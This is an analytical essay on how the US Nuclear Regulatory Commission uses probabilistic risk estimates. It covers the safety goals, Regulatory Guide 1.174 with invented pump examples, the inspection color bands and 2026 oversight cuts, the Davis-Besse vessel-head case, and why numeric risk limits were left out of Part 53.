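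Nobody could check the health objectives by counting deaths, either. Among 100,000 people living within 10 miles of a plant (an illustrative figure), about 200 would die of cancer each year anyway, and a plant exactly at the objective would add one death every five years. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 14. *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (Stein, 2022) cites a National Academies pilot study of cancer near nuclear facilities, which was cancelled because it was unlikely to give definitive results. The paper concludes that the QHOs are "neither calculable nor measurable" in a way that suits performance-based rules. Stein is right about measurement, but the Surry analysts did calculate the health risks, though the result was uncertain.

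The surrogates work less well for reactors unlike Surry. CDF suits reactors with a solid core, where core damage marks the step from a fault to a serious accident. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is already liquid in normal operation, so "core melt" has no obvious meaning. Other designs seal the fuel in tiny coated particles meant to hold radioactive material even in an accident, and damage to a few particles would not be comparable to a melted core. Designers could define a new damage state for each reactor type, but they would also need new estimates of how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

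The result also depends on the reactor's size. White compares Surry, which has a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts, with a 5-megawatt microreactor, which would contain far less radioactive material. As a rough illustration, if the chance of a cancer death after an accident fell in proportion to power, it would be about 0.000008 for the microreactor, and the same derivation would allow core damage about once every four years. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is far stricter than the cancer objective requires for such a reactor, but hardly anyone would accept a reactor that wrecked its core every four years. In its 1986 statement, the NRC also wanted to prevent core damage because such accidents erode public confidence in nuclear power, whatever the radiation dose. The CDF benchmark helps protect that confidence, and a designer who replaces it with a health calculation loses that protection.

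An industry method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, uses the health objectives directly. It adds up the risk from all the accidents considered in licensing and compares the totals with those objectives, 5 in 10 million and 2 in 1 million.

### Goals for the fleet

The 1983 trial policy barred the NRC from using the goals in licensing and kept them out of its hearings. The final statement allowed information developed under the goals to be one factor in a licensing decision, but the goals did not replace the regulations and could not be the sole basis for a license.

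In 1987 the advisory committee recommended using the goals to judge the regulations rather than particular plants. It proposed estimating the risk at a sample of plants and treating the regulations as adequate if the plants licensed under them met the goals as a class. The staff set out their own plan in SECY-89-102 in March 1989, and the commissioners replied on June 15, 1990. They wrote that adequate protection is "a case by case finding" about a particular plant and site, whereas the goals are to be used in "a more generic sense and not to make specific ...". They saw no need to define adequate protection generally or to link it directly to the goals.

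The commissioners based this partly on PRA results, which showed the sampled plants doing better than the QHOs required but were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They let staff base guidance on CDF and containment objectives but did not make them requirements. An estimated risk above a QHO was not in itself a violation, and plants had to comply with every rule whatever their estimated risk. The 1995 policy statement on PRA likewise applied the goals to new requirements for plants in general.

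Travers (2001), then the NRC's top staff official, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced regulatory actions, chiefly through the guidelines for "backfits", or new requirements for existing plants. Unless a backfit is needed for adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would increase safety substantially and justify its cost, so the numbers used in this test restrict the NRC more than the plant. Under the 1995 guidelines, a cut in CDF of at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial. The median US plant's total CDF is only about half that, so even eliminating it would not reach that level. But staff also consider how likely the containment is to fail, so smaller improvements can still qualify.

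The safety goal policy statement has not changed since 1986, but the commissioners have sometimes described the goals in stronger terms. In 2020 they told staff that their policy on the goals and on safety performance provides "an acceptable minimum safety standard for new reactors", though in 2024 they refused to write the QHOs into a new reactor rule.

The 1990 direction also did not rule out using the surrogates to guide decisions about individual plants. In 1996 the advisory committee said the NRC "can and should" derive plant-specific guidelines from the goals and their subsidiary objectives. The following year, the staff's draft guide used CDF and LERF to help judge changes that plant owners proposed to their licenses.

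## How the NRC judges a change to a plant

The staff's draft became Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC announced in *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998). The guide's third revision, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how staff weigh a risk estimate against other considerations when an owner wants to change a plant's licensing basis. The licensing basis is the set of rules, commitments and safety analyses under which the plant holds its license. An owner might want to test certain valves less often, for example, or keep the plant running longer while a pump is under repair. The guide is not a regulation, so owners need not follow it. They can apply without any risk analysis, and staff will then normally judge the change by traditional engineering methods alone.

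The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk, rather than let owners remove every measure that adequate protection does not require. It did so because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. Reactors should therefore routinely run "at a prudent margin above adequate protection", and the benchmarks for CDF and LERF are one example of that margin.

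An invented application shows how the guide works. A plant has a CDF of 4 in 100,000 a year and a backup cooling pump that starts automatically if the main pumps fail. The automatic controls are old and expensive to maintain, so the owner wants to remove them and have operators start the pump by hand. The owner's analysts estimate that the core would depend on this pump alone 1.5 times in 10,000 years, and that operators would fail to start it in time in 2 percent of those cases. Treating the old controls as perfect, for simplicity, the change adds

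$$1.5 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.02 = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

core-damaging accidents a year, or 3 in a million.

### The five principles

A change must comply with existing regulations, remain consistent with defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, raise risk only slightly if at all, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. Staff consider these five principles together, and no single analysis is enough for approval. Only the limit on added risk uses reactor risk figures, so the other four principles could apply in general form to other technologies, including AI.

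To meet the first principle, the owner lists every rule, license condition and commitment that the change affects, looks up the original reason for each, and affirms that the plant will still comply. If a regulation requires the pump to start automatically, the owner must openly request an exemption.

Defense in depth takes up about nine pages of the guide, because the commissioners had twice told staff to describe it more precisely. The NRC counts four layers: a robust plant that suffers few disturbances, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds radioactive material, and emergency plans for the people outside. The owner has to answer seven questions about them:

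- Does the change upset the balance among the layers?
- Does it rely too heavily on procedures and training in place of equipment?
- Does it reduce redundancy, independence or diversity?
- Does it weaken protection against common-cause failure?
- Does it weaken the barriers around the radioactive material?
- Does it create new opportunities for human error?
- Does it depart from the intent of the plant's design criteria?

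On the first question, the owner can cite PRA results but can't rely on them alone, since a PRA leaves out unforeseen failures. The guide is less strict on redundancy, where the owner mainly has to show that any reduction does not significantly increase risk, so this part of the check on the PRA depends largely on the PRA itself. Throughout, the test is whether the change has a "significant" effect, which the NRC does not define with a number here.

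To show that a change leaves enough safety margin, the owner shows that the plant will still meet approved engineering codes and the acceptance criteria in its safety analysis, or proposes new criteria that leave enough room for errors in the analysis and data. In the pump example, suppose the fuel would start to overheat after 30 minutes without cooling and crews in a simulator take 12 minutes to start the pump. The margin is 18 minutes, and the staff would want to know how much of it would remain if conditions were worse than in the simulator.

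The fourth principle requires an estimate of the change in CDF and LERF. The PRA used for the estimate has to represent the plant as actually built and operated. The more an application relies on the PRA, the more complete NRC staff expect it to be.

Under the fifth principle, the owner proposes how to measure whether equipment and people perform as the analysis assumed. The NRC worries most about a change that affects many similar components, because those components could deteriorate together. When uncertainty is high, its staff expect the owner to introduce the change in stages. The owner keeps the monitoring results on site for inspectors and does not have to report them.

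Monitoring can check the inputs to the calculation much better than the result. An increase of 3 core-damaging accidents per million years is too small to observe. But if crews practice starting the pump 150 times, a failure rate of 2 percent would produce about 3 failures, and a rate of 10 percent about 15. The drills would therefore expose a large error in the assumed failure rate, provided crews behave roughly the same way in a real accident.

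### Regions and blurred boundaries

Staff decide whether an increase in risk is small by checking it against the numbers in the guide. For larger increases, they also check the plant's total risk.

| Region | Increase in CDF per year | Increase in LERF per year | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Staff consider the change without requiring a calculated total |
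| II | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Staff consider it only if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 1 in 10,000, or total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Staff would not normally consider it |

A change that clearly lowers a metric satisfies the principle for that metric. Even in Region III, staff focus on reducing risk if there are signs that the plant's total is considerably above the benchmark.

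The pump application falls in Region II for CDF. It qualifies on CDF because the total would be 4.3 in 100,000, less than half the benchmark. The owner must also pass on LERF. If the containment would fail early in 5 percent of the added accidents, LERF rises by 1.5 in 10 million, which is also in Region II. If it would fail early in 40 percent of them, LERF rises by 1.2 in a million and the application falls in Region I, although the increase in CDF is the same.

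The NRC warns against treating these boundaries as exact. The guide calls them "intentionally blurry" to show that the agency keeps its discretion, and PRA is too approximate for a change to be placed in a region "based purely on the numerical results". An owner whose change falls in Region I can argue that it belongs in Region II, perhaps because the analysts made pessimistic assumptions or left out a benefit. Staff examine an application more closely as the change approaches a boundary. If the change reaches or slightly exceeds one, the owner has to address, among other things, how realistic the largest contributions to the estimate are, how much risk earlier changes have added, how the change would burden operators, and whether a less risky version is practical. Critics think this discretion favored the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

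The boundaries are firm only when a plant's owner approves a change itself, which the NRC allows for some kinds of change. The owner must then treat a result above the guideline as a failure, but can apply to the NRC, which may still approve the change. This division seems sensible, since an owner has an interest in finding reasons to exceed a guideline.

The limit also applies to each change separately, so small increases can add up. Starting from 4 in 100,000, an owner could make 19 changes like this one and reach a total CDF of 9.7 in 100,000, more than twice the original figure. The guide therefore tells staff to consider the cumulative effect as well.

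### Mean values and sensitivity studies

The first comparison uses mean values, and calculating the mean has a trap when several components share one uncertain input. Suppose two identical pumps fail independently, but analysts don't know whether pumps of this type fail 0.2 percent or 1.8 percent of the time and consider the two equally likely. The mean failure rate is 1 percent, and squaring it gives 1 in 10,000 for losing both pumps. The correct mean is the average of the two squares:

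$$\frac{0.002^2 + 0.018^2}{2} = 1.64 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is 64 percent higher, because if one pump is of a bad type, the other is too. The guide calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Owners have to account for it or show that it doesn't affect the decision.

To address doubts about the model itself, the owner reruns the calculation under other reasonable assumptions, especially ones that make rejection more likely. In the pump example, the obvious assumption to vary is the 2 percent chance that operators fail. If the true figure is 10 percent, the change adds 1.5 in 100,000 and falls in Region I. It enters Region I when the chance of operator failure reaches about 6.7 percent.

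With this study, staff only have to judge whether crews under stress might fail more than once in 15 attempts, which is more manageable than deciding whether 3 in a million is right. A higher failure rate is hard to rule out, given Apostolakis's doubts about how well PRAs handle operator errors during accidents. If the result doesn't hold under the alternative assumption, the owner can add a protection or more monitoring.

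Sensitivity studies only have to test reasonable alternatives to an assumption. Under the industry standard the guide uses, an alternative is reasonable only if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's. An owner can therefore leave out a worrying hypothesis that has only minority support, even though such hypotheses sometimes turn out to be right.

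Risks missing from the PRA are even harder to handle. The owner can extend the analysis, accept stricter guidelines, or argue that the missing risks would not affect the decision. A neater option is to design the change so that it doesn't affect those risks. For example, if the PRA covers only full-power operation, the owner could keep the pump's automatic controls active whenever the reactor is shut down.

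### When fire risk is added

The plant's CDF of 4 in 100,000 counts only equipment faults and other events that start inside the plant, excluding fires. This omission is serious because internal fires contribute significantly to CDF in the current fleet, according to a review of plant PRAs by NRC staff. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that finding.

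Suppose a fire analysis adds 7 in 100,000 to the baseline CDF, bringing it to 11 in 100,000, or 1.1 in 10,000. The proposed change still adds 3 in a million, but the owner can no longer show that total CDF is below 1 in 10,000, so the application fails the condition for Region II. The increase from the change might also be larger if smoke could keep operators from reaching the pump.

The owner could not avoid this by leaving fire out. Under NRC policy, when a hazard would affect the decision and a staff-endorsed PRA standard covers it, the owner should assess the hazard with a PRA that meets the standard. The new total could still be disputed, because analysts often treat less important fires pessimistically, and adding a pessimistic fire estimate to a realistic estimate of other risks makes the total hard to interpret. If a more detailed study lowered the fire estimate to 5 in 100,000, the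 baseline would be 9 in 100,000 and the application would qualify again.

The owner could also reroute some cables, which might cut fire risk by 2 in 100,000. If the owner submitted both changes together, CDF would fall by 1.7 in 100,000 overall. The NRC allows combined requests, but the changes should normally be related, and together they shouldn't create important new accident sequences. The owner also may not offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events with a decrease in risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes, even if total risk doesn't rise.

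### Passing on the number and failing on defense in depth

Now suppose the plant has hardly any fire risk, so the baseline really is about 4 in 100,000. The application passes the numerical test, but staff could still refuse it under the second principle. The owner would be replacing equipment with human action, and the guide suggests that reliance on a program such as training may be excessive when it replaces an engineered means of performing a safety function. The change would also give operators a new task during an accident, and the owner would have to show that they would perform it very reliably.

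In a different proposal, the owner replaces the old controls with simpler automatic ones that fail 2 percent of the time. The added CDF is again 3 in a million. A risk-based regulator would have to treat the two proposals alike, but a risk-informed regulator could approve the new controls and reject the manual start.

The 2 percent figure for the controls is more trustworthy than the 2 percent figure for the crew. Engineers can test the controls hundreds of times under realistic conditions, but nobody can test how a crew will behave in an accident it has never faced. An owner might reasonably object that equal risks deserve equal treatment, but that objection would succeed only if both figures were equally trustworthy.

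### Color bands for inspection findings

The NRC treats numerical boundaries more strictly when it inspects plants. In April 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, replacing a system that, according to King, people viewed as inconsistent and highly subjective. When inspectors find that an owner has performed poorly, staff rate the finding by how far the resulting condition raised the plant's risk above its normal level. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets out four bands:

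| Color | Increase in CDF per year | Increase in LERF per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1 in 10 million | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10 million, up to 1 in a million | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | High |

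The first two boundaries are the same as those in Regulatory Guide 1.174, but here they separate categories of findings, and those above Green feed into the Action Matrix, a table the NRC uses to decide how closely to supervise a plant.

The rating also depends on how long the problem lasted, and so partly on how quickly someone noticed it. Suppose the owner of the example plant wrote a faulty procedure that would have stopped operators from starting the backup pump. Without the pump, CDF would rise by about 1.5 in 10,000 a year. If the error lasted 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase comes to about 3 in 100,000 and the finding is Yellow. The same error would have been White if it had lasted 18 days, and Green if it had lasted two.

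The process still meets the NRC's definition of risk-informed. A panel reviews any finding that might be White or worse, and the agency aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. Some areas, such as security, use criteria other than CDF, and the color never excuses a violation. But an owner with an estimate of 1.1 in a million has good reason to argue over a single assumption, because a slightly lower result would turn a White finding Green.

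The NRC has changed its descriptions of the bands more than the numbers. The NRC (2015) described the significance of Yellow findings as "substantial", while the 2026 edition describes it as "moderate". A Red finding used to indicate an unacceptable loss of safety margin, but now it "may be associated with" such a loss. The numerical boundaries for both colors are the same in the two editions.

### The 2026 changes to oversight

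The commissioners revised the Action Matrix first, in a decision of January 26 that Safford (2026) recorded in *Staff Requirements*. White findings that owners identify themselves no longer count in the matrix, although inspectors still follow them up. This rewards owners for looking for problems. Multiple White findings also no longer move a plant from the matrix's second column to its third. Two findings of 9 in a million each would total 18 in a million, which would be Yellow as a single finding. The NRC's response therefore depends more than before on how it divides problems into findings.

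On March 25 the commissioners approved larger changes to inspections, after a 2024 law and a May 2025 executive order both pressed the agency to reduce its burden on industry. King, the NRC's top staff official, had proposed cutting routine inspection at a typical site by 38 percent, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, that reduction also includes changes made in 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections.

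The commissioners changed the staff's plan in two ways. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) reports that they kept a team inspection of how owners find and fix their own problems, which staff had wanted to fold into smaller reviews. It will happen every three years with two fewer inspectors. Staff had also proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, and the commissioners made it every three years. *Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) lists the retained team inspection at 35 hours a year. By rough arithmetic, the two changes bring the total down to about 1,160 hours, a cut of 42 percent.

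The March decision also made it harder to record a Green finding. Inspectors now generally need to show an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not have done its job. A loss of margin that leaves equipment operable counts as minor and gets no color, though the owner must still correct any violation. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the new screening, in force since May 18, adds numerical thresholds early in the process to make decisions more consistent. The boundaries between Green, White, Yellow and Red did not change.

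Staff needed to make screening more consistent. Inspectors had interpreted the old screening questions differently, and the number of Green findings varied widely between NRC regions, most of all in 2013. But staff could have made screening consistent without raising the threshold. The higher threshold removes information about shrinking margins, even though the NRC still protects those margins when an owner asks to change a plant. One regional official refused to concur with the screening proposal, and the NRC has not published the objection.

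King justified the inspection cuts by pointing to the fleet's record. Events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Emergency shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the program's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings above Green per year has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC revised its security thresholds. The shutdown count is the strongest evidence because it hardly depends on how hard inspectors look. But plants made these improvements under the old level of inspection, so the trends don't show that they will stay as safe with much less.

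The staff acknowledged that smaller inspections might miss hidden design problems and detect declining performance later. The commissioners allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines significantly, and a review is due by December 2028. Reviewers will have to rely mainly on shutdowns, near misses and the more serious findings, because the new screening will probably reduce the number of Green findings whether or not plants get safer.

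## Davis-Besse and the criticism that flexibility favors the operator

Davis-Besse is a pressurized-water reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, which FirstEnergy ran in 2001. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel (the vessel head) and contain the drives that raise and lower the control rods. In spring 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several such nozzles. If a crack like this grows far enough, the pressure in the vessel can eject the nozzle, and cooling water then escapes through a hole two to four inches wide.

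In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, or to explain why their plants would still meet the rules until they were inspected. The inspection requires shutting down the reactor. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the owners of all but two of these reactors planned to meet the date. The owner of one, D.C. Cook in Michigan, asked for about two more weeks. FirstEnergy, which owned the other, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refueling shutdown on March 31, 2002.

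### Four principles unmet

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so its staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which sets out five principles for license changes. A senior official told GAO that this was the agency's first use of the process for an operational decision, and that Davis-Besse was "a learning tool".

In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant met only the first principle, compliance with regulations. The inspection rules did not require workers to remove the insulation above the head, so nobody could see all the nozzles. The staff therefore could not confirm defense in depth, safety margins or adequate monitoring. They also judged the added risk to be close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain. According to GAO, by late November they also doubted that the plant complied with regulations, though the NRC later denied this.

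On November 21 the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down. The NRC had issued such an order for an operating plant only once, in 1987, after it caught control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At the end of November the agency told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, to run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC accepted within days.

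One NRC official called the company's measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think the operator mattered, but they learned after the decision that he would also have his regular duties. GAO found no record of any analysis showing how the offer satisfied the principles the plant had failed in September.

The NRC published its reasons a year later, in December 2002, and summarized them in a reply to GAO's draft (NRC, 2004). It said defense in depth was sufficient because all three barriers around the radioactive material were "intact and reliable", and margins were sufficient because even the largest cracks at other plants had left the nozzles far from breaking. It also said the added risk was within the guide's limits, and monitoring was irrelevant to a decision that applied for six weeks. The staff had studied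 crack growth since September, but nobody had looked at the head, which was why the plant had failed three of the principles.

### One estimate in two regions

The staff estimated that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant 0.02 times a year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the core, 0.0027. Multiplied together, these give

$$0.02 \times 0.0027 = 5.4 \times 10^{-5}$$

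core-damaging accidents a year, or 54 in a million. That is more than five times the boundary of Region I, where the NRC would not normally consider a change. The staff then multiplied by a tenth, for a delay of about seven weeks, and after rounding got 5 in a million, which is in Region II.

GAO held that the yearly rate was the figure to compare with the guide. Its consultants compared the NRC's method to excusing a motorist who drives at 100 miles an hour a tenth of the time because his average speed is only 10. The NRC replied that unless the rate was adjusted for the length of the delay, a seven-week delay would look as risky as a year's delay. GAO also reported that it found no evidence of this interpretation in the NRC's records before February 2004, by which time GAO's consultants had already challenged the estimate.

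The NRC was right that duration matters, and it also counts duration when rating inspection findings. But Regulatory Guide 1.174 was written for lasting changes, and a regulator who can multiply risk by time can make almost any danger look small by approving it in short pieces. By the NRC's method, the risk over the 47 days to February 16 is about 7 in a million without the rounding. Over the 90 days to March 31, FirstEnergy's original request, it is about 13 in a million, which is in Region I. The compromise date therefore moved the plant out of Region I, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason.

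Officials disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced the decision. Some told GAO that they accepted the February date largely because of it. One had discounted it entirely but still favored the delay, and another had wanted the shutdown order because the data were too poor for a good estimate. A process that combines several factors can accommodate all three positions, but without records, outsiders cannot tell which one determined the decision.

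### The cavity

After the shutdown, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head. Operators dissolve this acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, and it can corrode ordinary steel. Three nozzles had cracks, much as the staff had predicted. While repairing one of them in March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through about six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick to keep the water in. The lining was never designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

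The risk estimate included nozzles breaking off but not corrosion of the reactor head. The NRC defended this by saying that leaks at six similar reactors had left only dry crystals and no corrosion, and that its staff believed FirstEnergy had been cleaning the head. GAO's consultants thought the agency should have known better. In industry tests reported in 1987, boric acid corroded carbon steel at about 0.4 inches a month. In an internal 1994 memo, the NRC recognized that a cracked nozzle could cause the head to corrode, but set the issue aside because the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years.

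The staff had not calculated an uncertainty range either. The consultants believed that a proper range would have been so wide that the estimate was of questionable value. Even that range would not have accounted for the corrosion.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated how close the plant had come to an accident in the year before the discovery. By then inspectors had found two more defects. Debris could have blocked the sump from which the emergency pumps draw water later in an accident, and the high-pressure pumps would probably have failed if the water carried even a little debris. FirstEnergy had assumed much more reliable backup systems when it calculated its figure of 0.0027.

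| Estimate | Hazard covered | Period | Added chance of core damage, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff, 2001 | Nozzle failure | One year | 54 |
| NRC staff, 2001 | Nozzle failure | About seven weeks | 5 |
| NRC, 2005 | Nozzle failure and corroded head | One year | Above 100 |
| NRC, 2005 | Nozzles, head, sump and pumps | One year | 6,000 |

The original estimate is best compared with the third row, because the staff had not set out to assess the sump or the pumps. The analysts gave no exact figure for the head alone, so the original estimate may have been off by a factor of two or by much more. The figure in the last row is over 100 times the figure in the first. The NRC rated the head a Red inspection finding, the sump Yellow and the pumps White. Rating them separately hid most of the danger, because the weak head made it likely that the plant would need the sump and pumps, which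 would have failed.

The 2005 figures are uncertain too. The analysts relied on expert judgment about how fast the cavity had grown, and they reran the analysis under different assumptions instead of calculating a formal uncertainty range. Their central figures imply roughly a one in five chance that the head would have leaked or burst during the year.

### Cost and the burden of proof

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that the delay "was driven in large part" by a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before acting.

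Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, replied for the commissioners, whom he chaired. They accepted only part of one of the five findings, agreeing that the staff should have documented the decision earlier and made sure they understood the company's measures. On cost, Meserve argued that the expert staff had unanimously agreed there was no significant safety concern before allowing the delay. He added that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about cracks, and that blaming them for corrosion nobody knew about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

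GAO found no evidence in the agency's records to support or refute the finding on cost. The finding on proof is better supported. Davis-Besse's license allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, and NIRS, an antinuclear group, pointed out that the plant had to begin shutting down within six hours of identifying such a leak. The staff thought a leak was likely, since all six reactors from the same manufacturer had leaked, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed. But the staff believed they could not order a shutdown for a license violation without direct proof, which they could get only by shutting the plant down. Meserve answered that the draft order rested on a different ground, the lack of reasonable assurance of safety, which does not require absolute proof. That makes the decision harder to defend, because the agency could have ordered a shutdown without proving there was a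 leak.

### What a binding limit would have changed

If the boundary of Region I had been a binding limit on the yearly rate, the plant would have had to shut down by December 31. If it had been a binding limit on the risk accumulated during the delay, FirstEnergy could have run the plant until February 16 but not until March 31. The shutdown date would have depended on how the limit was drafted, and the drafters probably would not have had a cracked vessel head in mind.

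The NRC (2004) noted that a December shutdown would have uncovered the same corrosion, but it would also have avoided seven weeks of operation with a badly weakened head. If the risk in the 2005 analysis was spread evenly over the year, the chance of core damage during those weeks was about 8 in 10,000.

A binding risk limit would not have helped while the cavity was growing, because no risk estimate included the cavity. It would also have given FirstEnergy a stronger reason to dispute the inputs. The staff had credited the company's 1996 head inspection but not its 1998 and 2000 inspections, because the company had documented those too poorly. Crediting them would have lowered the estimate, and an agency bound by the result would have found it harder to say that it did not trust the number.

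The ban on leakage was already a binding rule, and it failed because the staff thought they had to prove a violation. A numeric limit would have the same weakness if the regulator had to prove that the risk was too high. In this case, who had to produce the evidence mattered more than whether the number was binding. If the NRC had treated December 31 as the default and made FirstEnergy show that the head was sound, the company would have had to inspect it.

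GAO did not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time. It recommended written guidance on shutdowns that would specify how much weight to give each factor and how good the evidence must be. GAO described this as "a more structured" risk-informed approach rather than a risk-based one. The NRC refused, saying that its existing guidance was robust and that senior managers could handle the unusual cases.

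### Whether risk results only relax the rules

The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics complain more broadly that the NRC uses risk results mainly to relax requirements and that plants' PRAs are too uneven to justify it. The procedures do favor relaxing requirements. An owner applies for a change when a PRA shows that a rule is stricter than the risk warrants, but has no reason to apply when it shows the opposite. The NRC usually has to satisfy its own backfit test before it can add a requirement.

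GAO's *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, testimony to Congress in early 1999, supports both halves of the complaint. The NRC expected the approach to reduce unnecessary burden without reducing safety. Its staff advised making risk-informed rules voluntary, partly because they would struggle to show that mandatory ones improved safety. Neither the agency nor the industry had a standard for the quality of a PRA. Inspections of 26 plants had also found that some owners lacked accurate records of their plants' designs, so a PRA based on those records may not match the actual plant.

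Yet the same testimony describes a plant where a risk study supported both loosening and tightening requirements. The owner found that 515 of the 635 valves and 12 of the 33 pumps covered by existing rules posed little risk. The study also identified 25 high-risk components that the rules treated no differently from the rest.

Risk results have also led to new requirements. The Reactor Safety Study and later PRAs drew attention to station blackout, in which a plant loses both the grid and its emergency generators. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to cool its core through a blackout of a specified length. Plant owners made many other improvements voluntarily. Gaertner and True describe how PRAs showed that the seals on a reactor's main circulation pumps can leak if they lose their cooling, which turns a power failure into a loss of coolant. Some owners then installed seal cooling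 that doesn't need station power. Nearly all of Gaertner and True's examples involve dangers outside the accidents that engineers had designed the plant for, so a purely deterministic regulator might never have looked for them.

Their data also show that plant performance improved between 1992 and 2000. Emergency shutdowns per plant fell more than fourfold, significant events fell about tenfold, and calculated core damage frequency also fell. But Michael Markley, an engineer on the staff of the NRC's advisory committee, noted that the paper seemed to promote a direct link between these gains and the use of risk information. Other things changed in those years too, including the opening of electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a commercial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns.

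During the same years, Davis-Besse's reactor head was corroding while the NRC rated the plant's owner a good performer. When the agency introduced its risk-informed oversight process in 2000, it dropped the procedure for inspecting boric acid corrosion programs. Inspectors had rarely used the procedure because other work took priority. Regulators can learn little from shutdown counts about slow damage to a part that nobody examines. After the corrosion was discovered, an NRC task force recommended reviewing how well risk methods handle passive components such as reactor vessels, but by 2004 the agency had postponed that review indefinitely for lack of resources.

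## Why the NRC kept numeric accident risk limits out of its 2026 reactor rule

The NRC had a chance to make its safety numbers binding when it wrote Part 53, a new licensing rule for reactors. It had developed its older rules, Parts 50 and 52, around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so the designer of a molten-salt reactor would need exemptions from many requirements. In 2019 Congress told the agency to write an optional alternative that would suit any reactor technology. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC finished more than a year before its end-of-2027 deadline. The agency published the rule on March 30, 2026, and according to NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), it took effect on April 29.

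The draft rule that NRC staff sent to the commissioners in March 2023 contained numeric limits on accident risk. Section 53.220 would have required applicants to show that a plant's total risk met the quantitative health objectives (QHOs), the 1986 goals for annual risk of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in 1 million for death from cancer. The test would have covered events ranging from expected ones to very unlikely accidents. Design-basis accidents had a separate criterion. The commissioners removed the numbers in March 2024, and the final rule doesn't contain them.

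### The staff's case for a number

The staff had drafted two routes to a license. Framework B kept the traditional structure of Parts 50 and 52. Framework A replaced many prescriptive requirements with performance standards and let applicants choose how to meet them. Only Framework A contained the QHOs.

The staff explained the difference in NRC's *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*. Under the old rules, the NRC presumes that a plant meeting all the requirements provides adequate protection. These include specific requirements for emergency cooling, reactor protection and electric power, which regulators added over decades of experience with water-cooled reactors. A designer using Framework A would not have to meet those specific requirements. The staff therefore wanted a fixed standard for total risk to replace them, and warned that without one they would need to write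 other rules instead.

They also considered three alternatives:

- The NRC could use only surrogates such as core damage frequency (CDF), but these don't suit every technology. The staff preferred to put the QHOs in the rule and let applicants develop surrogates to show that they met them.
- It could write new safety goals, which would significantly delay the rule.
- It could move the QHOs into guidance, but then it would need other binding criteria, and earlier attempts to write such criteria had relied largely on the QHOs anyway.

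On new goals, the staff added that the QHOs reflect society's acceptance of risk "as opposed to a level of risk chosen by the NRC". This is only partly true, because the background death rates come from society but the commissioners chose the 0.1 percent figure in 1986.

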